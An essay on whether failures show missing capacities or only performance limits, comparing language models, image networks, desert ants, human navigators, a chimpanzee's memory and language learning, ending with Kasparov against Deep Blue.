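MAKER closely resembles Turing's clerk, who does one step, leaves a note and forgets the rest. It shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure if something else keeps the notes and counts the votes. Every request included the strategy, so the result does not show that the model could have discovered the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues say that models usually produce the same strategy when nobody supplies one, but they did not make that part of the test.

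### What a failure can show

Experimenters can also limit how much a reasoning model writes before it answers, which is the closest equivalent to giving a person less time. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which models scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions when they were allowed to write more. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that failure under a tight limit is not reliable evidence that a model lacks the competence.

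A higher token limit helps only if the model uses the extra tokens. Shojaee and colleagues' models wrote less when the puzzles became too hard, leaving part of their 64,000-token limit unused, so the results don't show what longer reasoning would have achieved. How the model uses its tokens also matters. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, which could use an equal number of tokens on repeated attempts. The two kinds solved about the same number of problems in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models did better on moderately difficult puzzles. Repeated attempts could therefore replace longer reasoning on MATH-500 but not on those puzzles.

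If a system improves when given more time or blank memory, its earlier failure was probably due to a limit on performance. This inference is weaker if the added resource supplies part of the method, as a code interpreter or a ready-made strategy does. A failure that persists is evidence of a missing capacity, but not proof, because the experimenter may have added the wrong thing. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a larger token allowance, a written algorithm and shorter requests all failed to get models reliably past about eight discs. A modest model later solved the puzzle with 20 discs when it was asked for one move at a time and the moves were chosen by voting.

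Evidence from inside a system can strengthen the case that it lacks a capacity. Bai and colleagues could read the running totals of a multiplication much more accurately from the activity inside a network that had learned to multiply than from one that had not, which suggests that the failing network never computed those totals properly. But the capacity was missing only from that trained network, since another with the same design had learned the method.

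## Animal navigation and memory: experiments on capacities people may lack

If Chomsky is right that desert ants exceed people at navigation in principle, then giving people time and paper should not help them navigate the way it helps them multiply. Biologists have tested how the ants navigate, mainly in the salt pans of Tunisia, and psychologists have given people similar tasks.

### How a desert ant gets home

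The best-studied species, *Cataglyphis fortis*, feeds on insects that have died in the heat. Its foraging runs can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. The ground is flat and almost bare, the nest entrance is a small hole, and the ants lay no scent trails. An ant wanders until it finds food, then runs home in a nearly straight line.

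In *Path integration as the basic navigation mechanism of the desert ant Cataglyphis*, Ronacher (2008) describes a test that shows how these ants find their way home. Experimenters catch an ant at its food and release it some distance away. The ant runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food. Then it turns sharply and searches in widening loops around the spot where the nest would have been. An ant with a mental map would have headed for the real nest, and one that was retracing a marked route would have behaved as if lost.

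The ant is using path integration. As Plus Magazine's *How do insects find their way home?* explains, each stretch of the walk is a vector, a pair of numbers giving the distance moved east and north. The home vector, which points straight back to the nest, is minus the sum of all the stretches:

**h** = −(**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**ₙ)

Suppose an ant walks 9 metres east, 12 north and 4 west, counting west and south as negative.

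| Leg | Position (east, north) | Home vector | Distance home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m east | (9, 0) | (−9, 0) | 9 m |
| 12 m north | (9, 12) | (−9, −12) | 15 m |
| 4 m west | (5, 12) | (−5, −12) | 13 m |

It has walked 25 metres, but the nest is only 13 metres away, about 23 degrees west of due south.

Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, stress that the ant keeps only its current home vector and updates it as it walks, so it doesn't have to remember its route. However long the walk, the vector takes only two numbers, and anyone could remember "5 east, 12 north". The task is hard for people because they have to know which way and how far they have walked, not because they lack the memory for it.

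### The compass and the stride counter

The ants find direction mostly from the sky. Scattered sunlight is polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and this direction varies across the sky in a pattern centred on the sun. The ant detects the pattern with the upper rim of its eye and compares it with a simplified built-in template. The template is slightly wrong, but this causes little error as long as the ant sees the same sky going out and coming back. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the ants also use the wind and the Earth's magnetic field as compasses.

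Biologists took longer to work out how ants measure distance. Ants carrying up to four times their own weight still judged it correctly, so they were not measuring effort. Ants with the lower half of their eyes painted over also judged it fairly well, so they did not depend on watching the ground go by. The remaining explanation was that ants use their steps, and Ronacher credits Matthias Wittlinger with the decisive experiment.

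Wittlinger and his colleagues trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder. There they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. They put each ant into a longer channel and noted where it stopped running and began to search for the nest. Each group had 25 ants. Ants with normal legs typically searched at 10.20 metres, ants on stilts at 15.30 metres, and ants on stumps at 5.75 metres. The experimenters returned the ants on stilts and stumps to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs. This time those on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25 metres, because their strides were now the same length in both directions.

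The ants therefore measure distance by their strides, but the changes in distance were larger than counting strides alone would explain. High-speed film of other ants suggested that the stilts should have lengthened the run home by 31.5% and the stumps should have shortened it by 27.7%. The actual changes were 50% and 43.6%. The experimenters had no firm explanation. One possibility they considered was that the ants also use the apparent movement of the ground, which is faster for eyes closer to it, but earlier work suggested that this effect is too small.

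The ants also allow for slopes when they measure distance. Ronacher and his colleagues trained some to walk 8.7 metres over a row of artificial hills that spanned a horizontal distance of only 5.2 metres. In a flat channel, these ants began searching after 4.7 metres, much closer to the horizontal distance than to the distance they had walked.

### An approximate rule with growing errors

Exact path integration takes some trigonometry. Suppose an ant at distance *r* from the nest takes a short step of length *s*, at an angle δ to the line from the nest through the ant. Its distance from the nest changes by *s* cos δ, and its bearing from the nest changes by (*s* sin δ)/*r* radians. For example, a 10-centimetre sideways step taken 10 metres from the nest barely changes the ant's distance and shifts its bearing by about 0.6 degrees.

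Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, found that ants don't follow this calculation exactly. The ants walked 10 metres along a channel, went round a bend, and walked another 5 metres to a feeder. When the experimenters released them on open ground, they consistently aimed to one side of where the nest should have been, and the size of the error depended on how sharp the bend was. From these errors, Müller and Wehner inferred that ants use an approximation rather than adding vectors "as a human navigator does".

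That remark is awkward for Chomsky, because it makes the human navigator's method the more accurate one. But the ant's approximation may not be a defect, since on ordinary foraging trips ants move in a way that makes most of these errors cancel out. Any remaining errors take the ant towards the first leg of its outward route, where it may meet familiar landmarks. Wehner and colleagues also warn that a rule describing the ant's behaviour need not be the mechanism in its brain. They point to a model of the nervous system that, with small adjustments, gives either the exact or the approximate answer.

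Small errors add up over distance, so an ant that sets off 5 degrees wrong from 100 metres away will miss its nest by about 9 metres. Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, moved ants from feeders 5, 10 and 20 metres from the nest to unfamiliar ground and recorded where they searched. The centre of the search was typically 2.00, 3.04 and 4.30 metres from the correct place, respectively. The error more than doubled, but as a share of the distance it fell from 40% to about 22%. Ants from the farther feeders searched more widely, which partly makes up for being less accurate. Merkle and colleagues also mention unpublished experiments in which continued training did not make the ants more accurate.

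### How flexible the ant's system is

Ants can use their vectors to return to a remembered feeder as well as to run home. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) showed in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* that ants can do this by comparing the feeder's position with their own, which amounts to subtracting one vector from another.

The same subtraction can produce a route that the ant has never taken. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres from the nest in a direction 45 degrees to one side. If the nest is at (0, 0) and A is at (0, 4.5), B is at about (4, 4), and the shortcut from A to B is (4, −0.5). The ants walked in channels that hid all landmarks. When they found feeder A missing and entered a side channel, 40 of 60 made their first turn on the side where B should have been. Random choices would produce a split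 that uneven in only one or two of every hundred experiments. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, eight turned on one side and nine on the other.

In other ways, the system is rigid. Voegeli and colleagues describe an ant that is carried from its food to its own nest entrance, where it can smell the nest and other ants are rushing in and out. It runs away because its home vector still points to a nest some distance off. In another experiment, researchers always moved the ants from the food to a nearby place before they set off for home. The ants adjusted their course a little, but even after dozens of trips they never learned to go straight back, which a person would soon learn to do without instruments.

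### People without sight or landmarks

In *Nonvisual Navigation by Blind and Sighted*, Loomis, Klatzky and colleagues (1993) gave people a small version of the ant's task. They led each person along two sides of a triangle, each 2 to 6 metres long, and asked the person to walk straight back to the start. The participants were blindfolded sighted people, people who had lost their sight, and people blind from birth or soon after. Their walks back varied with the shape of the triangle, so they were not guessing, but they were inaccurate. They tended to walk too far when the way back was short and not far enough when it was long. The three groups differed little, which suggests that people can integrate paths to some extent without ever having seen, and that years of getting about without sight do not make anyone very accurate.

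The errors seem to come mainly from the inputs to the calculation. Fujita, Klatzky and colleagues (1993) proposed that people misjudge the sides and the turn as they walk, then correctly work out the way home from those wrong estimates. This model fitted the triangle results well. In *Sources of Path Integration Error in Young and Aging Humans*, Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) traced most of the error to noise and bias in people's sense of their own speed. The error due to noise grew with distance walked, not with time elapsed. If people's running estimate of their position were fading, time should have mattered more.

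Human and ant errors also both grow with the distance walked. In an experiment by Harootonian, Wilson and colleagues (2020), people trying to return to their starting point on a treadmill that let them walk in any direction stopped short, and by more when the walk was longer. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, cite research showing that ants also underestimate how far they have walked, and by more as the distance grows.

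People are much worse at keeping a direction over a long walk. Souman, Frissen and colleagues (2009), in *Walking Straight into Circles*, asked six people to walk straight ahead for several hours through a large, flat forest. The four who walked under an overcast sky all walked in circles, and three of them crossed their own paths without noticing. The two who walked in sunshine kept an almost straight course, except at the beginning, when clouds still hid the sun. Other participants, blindfolded in an open field, sometimes walked in circles less than 20 metres across.

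It would be unfair to compare these blindfolded people with ants that could see the sky, but Ronacher also reports an experiment in which some ants couldn't see it for part of their route. He and his colleagues trained ants in a Z-shaped channel with two right-angled bends, then released them on open ground. Ants that had seen the sky all the way headed northwest, the correct direction. Other ants had walked the middle section under orange plastic, which hid the sun and blocked the ultraviolet light that their compass needs. These ants headed west, as if they had never walked that section.

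Blindfolded people in the triangle experiment did better than that in one respect, because they took account of a turn they could only feel. The two experiments differ too much to show that people sense turns better than ants do. But they do show that much of the ant's advantage depends on seeing the sky. People also walk much straighter when they can see the sun.

### The sailor with a compass

Before satellite navigation, a ship's navigator also did path integration. The compass gave the ship's heading, and the log gave its speed. An early log was a piece of wood on a knotted line, and sailors counted the knots that ran out in a fixed time. The navigator multiplied speed by time to get the length of each leg, drew the legs on a chart and measured the way home. Sailors called this dead reckoning, a term that biologists also use for what ants do.

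The compass and the log supply information, unlike the blank paper that people may use for arithmetic. But plotting a course on a blank chart needs only paper, and some of the information is available without instruments. Someone in the Tunisian desert can estimate direction from the sun, allowing roughly for the time of day, and distance by counting paces.

People have measured distance reliably by counting paces. Peter Hopkirk's *Trespassers on the Roof of the World* (1982) describes how the Survey of India trained Nain Singh to take about 2,000 paces to the mile and sent him into Tibet in the 1860s, disguised as a pilgrim. He moved one bead of a 100-bead rosary after every hundred paces and hid his notes in a prayer wheel. He used a compass for direction and measured distance by his steps, much as an ant does.

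People might lack any of the following, and the evidence is different for each:

- **A sensor.** The ant has a polarisation compass, and people have no useful equivalent. Many people can learn to see polarised light as a faint yellowish smudge, but it is of little help in finding the way. Extra time and paper would not supply the information that the ant gets from an overcast part of the sky with a little blue showing elsewhere.
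- **A built-in procedure.** Buehlmann (2018) calls the ants' path integration innate. People appear to have a built-in version too, but it is poor over long distances. They can replace it with arithmetic, which they have to learn.
- **Any way to the result.** People do have ways to find the direction and distance home, at least when they can see the sun. With a compass they can do it in cloudy weather as well.

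Chomsky's claim is true if capacity means what a creature can do with its own senses and without a learned method. But by that standard people also lack the capacity to multiply large numbers, because they have to learn long multiplication and its notation. Allowing learning for multiplication but not for navigation favours the ant from the start. If learning is allowed for both, the ant's remaining advantages are its polarisation compass and its speed and ease, and Chomsky treats a calculator's speed as a matter of performance rather than capacity.

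Chomsky has also made his point about airline pilots using migrating birds instead of insects, but that point is about how animals navigate. The claim that ants exceed people is about what each can achieve, and a pilot who reaches the right airport is evidence about what people can achieve. Chomsky doesn't count instruments as part of human capacity, but this excludes only the compass, not a person's ability to navigate by the sun and counted paces.

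A fair test would let people see the sky, practise with feedback and take notes. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an equal distance for ants and people. An ant's normal stride is about 13 millimetres, so 10 metres is roughly 770 strides. The same number of human steps would cover over half a kilometre. Souman and colleagues showed that people can use the sun to walk in a straight line, but they did not ask them to wander and then find their way back to a small hole.

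### Polynesian navigation

Traditional Pacific navigators sailed without a compass, log or written chart. David Lewis, who sailed with some of them, described their methods in *We, the Navigators* (1972). The navigators learned the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set, and steered by these at night. By day they used the sun and the direction of the ocean swell, which an experienced navigator can feel through the hull's movement. They judged speed by watching the water go past. They used these observations to keep a running estimate of how far they had come and in what direction, which is path integration done from memory.

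Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia estimate their progress by thinking of the canoe as standing still while the islands move past it, as Edwin Hutchins explains in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). They choose a reference island off to one side, usually too far away to see, and imagine it sliding backward under one star after another. Each star it passes marks the end of one stage of the voyage. A European navigator would track the same changes by drawing lines on a chart, but the Micronesian method needs no drawing.

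In 1976, Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* about 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. The organisers wanted to show that ancient Polynesians could have made such voyages deliberately. Piailug had to keep track of his position over a long distance, but his target was much larger than an ant's nest, because the Tuamotu Islands stretch for hundreds of kilometres across the approach to Tahiti. Navigators can also find an island they can't yet see by watching seabirds that fish far out during the day and fly back to land in the evening. The wide target and the birds allow a navigator to reach land even if his estimate of his position is somewhat inaccurate, as search loops and landmarks do for the ant.

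Piailug had ordinary human senses and used knowledge he had learned from his elders since childhood. That makes his skill different from the ant's inborn one, but it is hard to argue that it was not a human capacity. If it was one, people can keep track of a long journey without instruments, and the claim that ants exceed them in principle has to be about something narrower, such as doing it without being taught.

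### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

Teaching and practice also matter in comparisons of memory. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) reported an experiment in which a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, seemed to outdo people. He had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath.

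Ayumu got about 80% of these trials right, and university students got about 40%. The students did about as well as Ayumu when they had 650 milliseconds to look, but their scores fell as the time got shorter, while his hardly changed. An interval of 210 milliseconds is too short for anyone to move their eyes from one numeral to the next, so Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, a detailed visual memory that some children seem to have and usually lose as they grow up.

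But Ayumu had practised for much longer than the students. In *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice at the same task, and their accuracy matched his. In *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?*, Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. Cook and Wilson concluded that there was no evidence that chimpanzees have a superior or different kind of spatial memory.

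Two or four people are enough to refute the claim that people could not do it. The results don't show how many others could learn, or whether the trained people remembered the numerals in the same way as Ayumu. They may have learned a trick for numerals on a screen through practice, as S.F. did for lists of digits.

Matsuzawa has suggested that human ancestors lost some of this immediate memory as they developed language. The trained students' results make that idea less necessary, since there may be no difference in capacity to explain. Chimpanzees might still learn the task faster. Testing this would require comparing how much practice chimpanzees and people need to reach the same score, while allowing for the students' existing ability to count.

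## Laboratory comparisons of people and programs

The chimpanzee Ayumu seemed to have a better memory than people until some people practised as he had. Comparisons of people with programs have the same problem, because the two rarely take a test under the same constraints. Firestone suggests three ways to make such tests "species-fair": imposing human limits on machines, imposing machine limits on humans, and fitting the task to each system. His examples come mainly from image recognition, where a program can do as well as people on ordinary photographs and still make absurd mistakes, such as calling an overturned school bus a snowplow.

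### A cat that passes for a dog

Someone who can inspect an image-recognition network can work out how to alter a picture so that the network mislabels it. In a well-known case, a network labelled a panda as a gibbon after changes too faint to store in an ordinary image file. Some researchers concluded that networks and people process images in very different ways. Firestone replies that the network and the people never received the same image. A screen may not show the changes, and human eyes are sharp only at the centre of their view, so the detail may be lost before the mind can use it.

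Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave ten networks a similar handicap by putting a model of the retina in front of each, which blurred pictures more towards the edges. They then searched for alterations that would make the networks mistake a cat for a dog without changing any pixel by more than about an eighth of the brightness scale. The alterations were visible, but someone with unlimited time would still see a cat.

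Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them. The inverted alterations degraded the picture about as much but no longer steered the networks towards the other animal. They also showed people objects that were neither cat nor dog, such as an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People made more mistakes with the upright alterations than with the inverted ones. When neither answer was right, they tended to choose the animal that the alteration was designed to suggest.

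The experiment limited the people as well as the machines, although Firestone treats it as a case of limiting the machines. A glimpse that short leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections, which these networks lacked. With unlimited time, the difference between people and networks returns. Lack of time to look again is an incidental limit for a person, but it doesn't limit these networks, because they would give the same answer however long they had.

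### Choosing from the machine's labels

A network trained on a fixed set of labels can output only those labels. If "blob" isn't one of them, it may label an orange-yellow blob "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put people under the same restriction. They used 48 meaningless patterns that the network AlexNet had classified as familiar objects. Two hundred people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other patterns, and guessed which was AlexNet's. The participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

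People's agreement with AlexNet went beyond crude resemblance. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel", people still preferred AlexNet's first choice more often than chance for 71% of the patterns. In another version, people chose from all 48 labels, and AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance.

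Some of the other figures are weaker than they sound. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels, 81% of the patterns showed agreement above chance. But chance is about 2% with 48 labels, so a pattern could count even if only one person in 20 chose AlexNet's label. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that the agreement was weak and highly variable, and they thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and alternative labels, among other things, agreement fell to near chance.

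A fixed list of labels makes a network look stranger than it is, because the network can't answer "none of these." But the reply gives good reason to doubt that people and networks see much the same thing in these patterns.

### Fitting the task to each system

Shimon Ullman and colleagues cut photographs into smaller and smaller patches. People could recognise an airplane from a patch showing its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch was slightly smaller. The accuracy of image networks declined gradually on the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people, unlike the networks, recognise objects by discrete features.

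The patches, however, came from experiments on people. Christina Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network, keeping the smallest patches that it could recognise. Firestone reports that the network's accuracy on these patches dropped just as sharply. This is to be expected, because a search that shrinks a picture until one viewer fails will stop where that viewer's accuracy drops, and another viewer may not fail at the same place. The original result showed that people and networks rely on different parts of a picture, but not that only people fail suddenly.

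Networks can also fail because of their training. When a picture shows a cat with the texture of elephant skin, many networks label it "elephant", while people label it "cat". Robert Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, and the networks began to classify by shape. They had been able to learn this method but had not learned it from their original training.

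### Same or different

One difference remained under all three of Firestone's rules. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one was inside the other. But all nine performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People need about six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

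People did better than the networks, so human limitations can't explain the result. The range of answers can't explain it either, because people and networks chose between the same two. Ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks, so the drawings didn't suit only people. Firestone compares the networks to Nim, the chimpanzee who never learned syntax even when he could sign. He limits his conclusion to networks of that design and says another test might still reveal the ability.

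Later networks did much better. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke and colleagues trained a larger network that had already learned to recognise photographs, and it got over 90% of the same-or-different problems right. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers (2022) found that such networks often failed when the test shapes were drawn in a different style from the training shapes, so they may have learned something narrower than sameness. But in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some transformers were almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of image.

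The failure was therefore limited to artificial networks with particular designs and kinds of training. People may still learn such a task from fewer examples. The most successful transformers had first trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, although people also come to the experiment with years of visual experience.

### Examples, instructions and sentences

As Millière and Rathkopf describe, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) tested language models' grammar in two ways. They showed a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Comparing probabilities gave different and often better results. The question also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly, which even a fluent speaker can be bad at. Hu and Frank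 found that this extra demand lowered the performance of smaller and less trained models most.

A similar mismatch affected a test by Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) of whether people and language models could match verbs to the right nouns when one clause sat inside another, as in Chomsky's sentence about the man, the boy and the students. In "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "holds" goes with "the man" and "are" with "the keys". People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

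The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the test sentences. Andrew Lampinen (2023) first gave large models a few examples, still much less than the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, and could handle deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human results found that people may have started at chance on the hardest sentences.

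A few examples could not have taught the models English, so the models must already have had most of what the task required. The examples probably showed them what kind of text to continue. Training may have had a similar effect on people, but it may also have taught them a technique for keeping track of the nouns. Either way, the original result does not support the view that people have a capacity for nesting that models lack.

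### Letters in a strange order

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether an obstacle is incidental. Taylor Webb and colleagues (2023) gave people and language models puzzles such as "If A B C becomes A B E, what does M N O become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is M N Q. The models matched or beat the average person on many of these and other analogies.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins R F K D T M B W and R F K becomes R F T, then D T M should become D T W, because W is two places after M, just as T is two places after K. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

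Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the new puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly. A model that could write and run code solved the puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Webb and colleagues, and note that people also have to keep count but can look back at the printed alphabet.

The reply shows that the model could work out what to count. Whether that is enough to show reasoning by analogy depends on whether such reasoning includes carrying out the steps, which no experiment can decide. Printing a number beside each letter would be a cleaner test than providing a code interpreter, because it would help both people and models without supplying a way to execute instructions. If the models still failed, difficulty with counting would be a less convincing explanation.

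Every matched comparison risks this kind of dispute, because a determined defender can find an auxiliary factor behind any failure. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the factor lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity in question. Experiments can establish whether it lowers performance, but judging its independence requires a definition of the capacity, preferably one given before the results are in.

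### The idealised human

Critics can also make a program look worse by judging it against an inflated picture of human ability, a mistake Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. Researchers have made the same mistake with animals, comparing children tested on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees tested behind Plexiglas by strangers. They overlooked the help the children were getting because they assumed human intelligence doesn't need any.

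Buckner thinks that people make the same mistake when they say networks need far more examples than humans do. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it. The brain may then replay those views many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that it would be fairer to count tens of thousands of examples than one.

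That count favors the networks, because thousands of nearly identical views of one toy teach less about toys in general than thousands of different toys would. Buckner admits it is hard to decide what should count. His argument shows that "one example" is too low a figure for the infant, but not that infants and networks learn equally fast.

He also questions whether networks are always wrong about adversarial images. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on such images, and the networks then classified ordinary photographs well. This suggests that the networks had learned real patterns that people don't notice. If so, an adversarial image shows an ability that people lack as well as a weakness in the network.

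People can also be at a disadvantage. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, point out that people get tired, forget instructions and do online experiments on screens of different sizes, none of which affects a program. They recommend trying out the task on a few people first and asking participants how they did it. A test of whether people can recognise something should not also measure how bored they get after hundreds of pictures.

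### Comparing answers on a large scale

Most of these disputes involve a few models and one kind of task. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, released September 2026) put 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers into a standard format and ran them on 50 language models. The experiments cover everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what someone wants, or where a falling object will land. A single specification produces both the web page for people and the prompt for models, so the instructions, materials and possible answers match closely.

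CogGym measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, whether or not the answers are right. The main score is R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. It ranges from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. To estimate the highest score one could expect, Wu and colleagues compared one half of the human participants with the other and adjusted for each half being smaller than the full group.

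| Material | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models resembled people more. Among models whose size is public, newer ones did not consistently do better than older ones of the same size. Over the same two years, models improved much faster on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

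Wu and colleagues tested whether the models differ from people because they reason better, using the 11 experiments that report accuracy. The results give no sign of this, though 11 experiments are too few to settle the matter. People averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that chance could explain. The model resembled people more closely in the experiments where it did better relative to them.

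Unreliable human data is not a good explanation either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

The low scores show that models answer differently from people, but not which capacities the models lack. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer, and a model that gives its own answers to these might still be able to predict people's answers if asked. R² also doesn't capture every difference, since a model that rated everyone 20 points more blameworthy than people did would still get a perfect score.

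Giving people and models the same materials is also only part of a fair test by Firestone's standard. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models' low scores on video may reflect trouble with visual perception or with very long inputs. If so, giving the models a written description of each video might remove much of the difference between their scores and people's, which would show that their reasoning about what happened is closer to people's than the video scores suggest.

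### Languages that people cannot learn

Removing obstacles helps less when people and programs already score equally and someone claims that their capacities differ. Chomsky, for example, thinks chatbots cannot in principle match human competence, however good their English, because they would learn impossible languages equally well.

As Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Chomsky attributes language learning to an innate faculty that limits which languages are possible for people. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" because it belongs to the main clause, not because they count words. Chomsky holds that no human language has a rule such as "move the fifth word", however simple it would be to state. If a program learns such rules as readily as the rules of human languages, its English must rest on something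 other than the human faculty.

Some evidence suggests that people find grammatical rules that depend on counting words unnatural. In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli describe Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages who could not look after himself. They taught him an invented language in which speakers show emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of a sentence. Neither he nor a comparison group of students worked out the rule.

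Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the other half of Chomsky's claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small language models from scratch on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. Another group used a marker, placed either immediately after the verb or four words later, to show whether the verb was singular or plural. Kallini and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted the next word of its own language.

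The models learned English more efficiently than the impossible languages. The difference was large for random shuffling and much smaller for the marker that required counting, which the models learned to a considerable extent. These results contradict the claim that such models learn every language equally well, but they don't show that languages are difficult for models and people for the same reasons.

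Randomly shuffling the words in each sentence would handicap any learner, because nobody can predict a random order, and ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders. Reversing every sentence is a fairer test because it loses no information. A perfect learner would predict each reversed sentence, taken as a whole, as well as the original, so a model that does worse on reversed English must have a bias towards the normal order.

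The counting test has a different weakness. Tim Hunter (2025) pointed out that the two markers differ in their distance from the verb as well as in the kind of rule that places them. Putting a marker immediately after the verb requires no knowledge of sentence structure, so the model could prefer that marker simply because it is close. A better test would compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker at the end of a phrase, as a human language might.

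Two other studies in 2025 extended the experiments beyond English and reached different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 12 languages from four families. The model could largely distinguish real languages from their impossible versions, though some impossible languages were easier for it than some real ones. They concluded that the model had some human-like biases, but weaker than people's. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of languages and alterations. They found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible version equally easily, and that no measure they tried separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

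*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which doubts that anyone could find evidence for an inner language faculty, also reports an experiment in which GPT-2 did worse on every impossible language than on English. In one of the impossible languages, the form of negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. An older kind of network fitted Chomsky's description better. If that result holds up, a preference for human-like languages depends partly on a network's design, and anyone making a claim about what programs can do in principle has to specify which designs it covers.

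Together these studies suggest that small transformers learn real languages slightly more easily than some altered versions, but not others. Chomsky is wrong if he means that the models learn all languages equally easily, but he may be right that they lack the sharp boundary he attributes to people. All these models were far smaller than current chatbots. A large enough model, with much more training, could learn the altered languages well too, so the difference might shrink further.

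If the boundary is missing, a person and a program might write equally good English but differ in what they could later learn. A test of their English would not reveal this difference, however carefully the experimenter matched the conditions.

The human half of the comparison is harder to complete. An experimenter can train a network on 100 million words of reversed English, about as many words as a child might hear in a dozen years, but nobody could raise a child that way. The evidence about people comes instead from adults who already speak a language, from brain scans, and from the absence of counting rules in known languages. That absence does not prove that children could not learn such rules, since people may have avoided them because they are inconvenient in conversation.

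## Chess and Go: what the record of play shows

Researchers can study people who have devoted their lives to chess or Go, whereas they could not raise a child on an impossible language. The best players compete under a clock and their moves are recorded, so researchers can check their decisions years later with programs stronger than any person. These records help researchers test Chomsky's explanation that grandmasters lose to programs because they play "with a bound on memory and time".

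### Kasparov against Deep Blue

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½, winning two of the six games, losing one and drawing three. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, or three minutes a move on average. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported that it examined about 126 million positions a second, which is roughly 23 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second would need about 700 years to examine that many.

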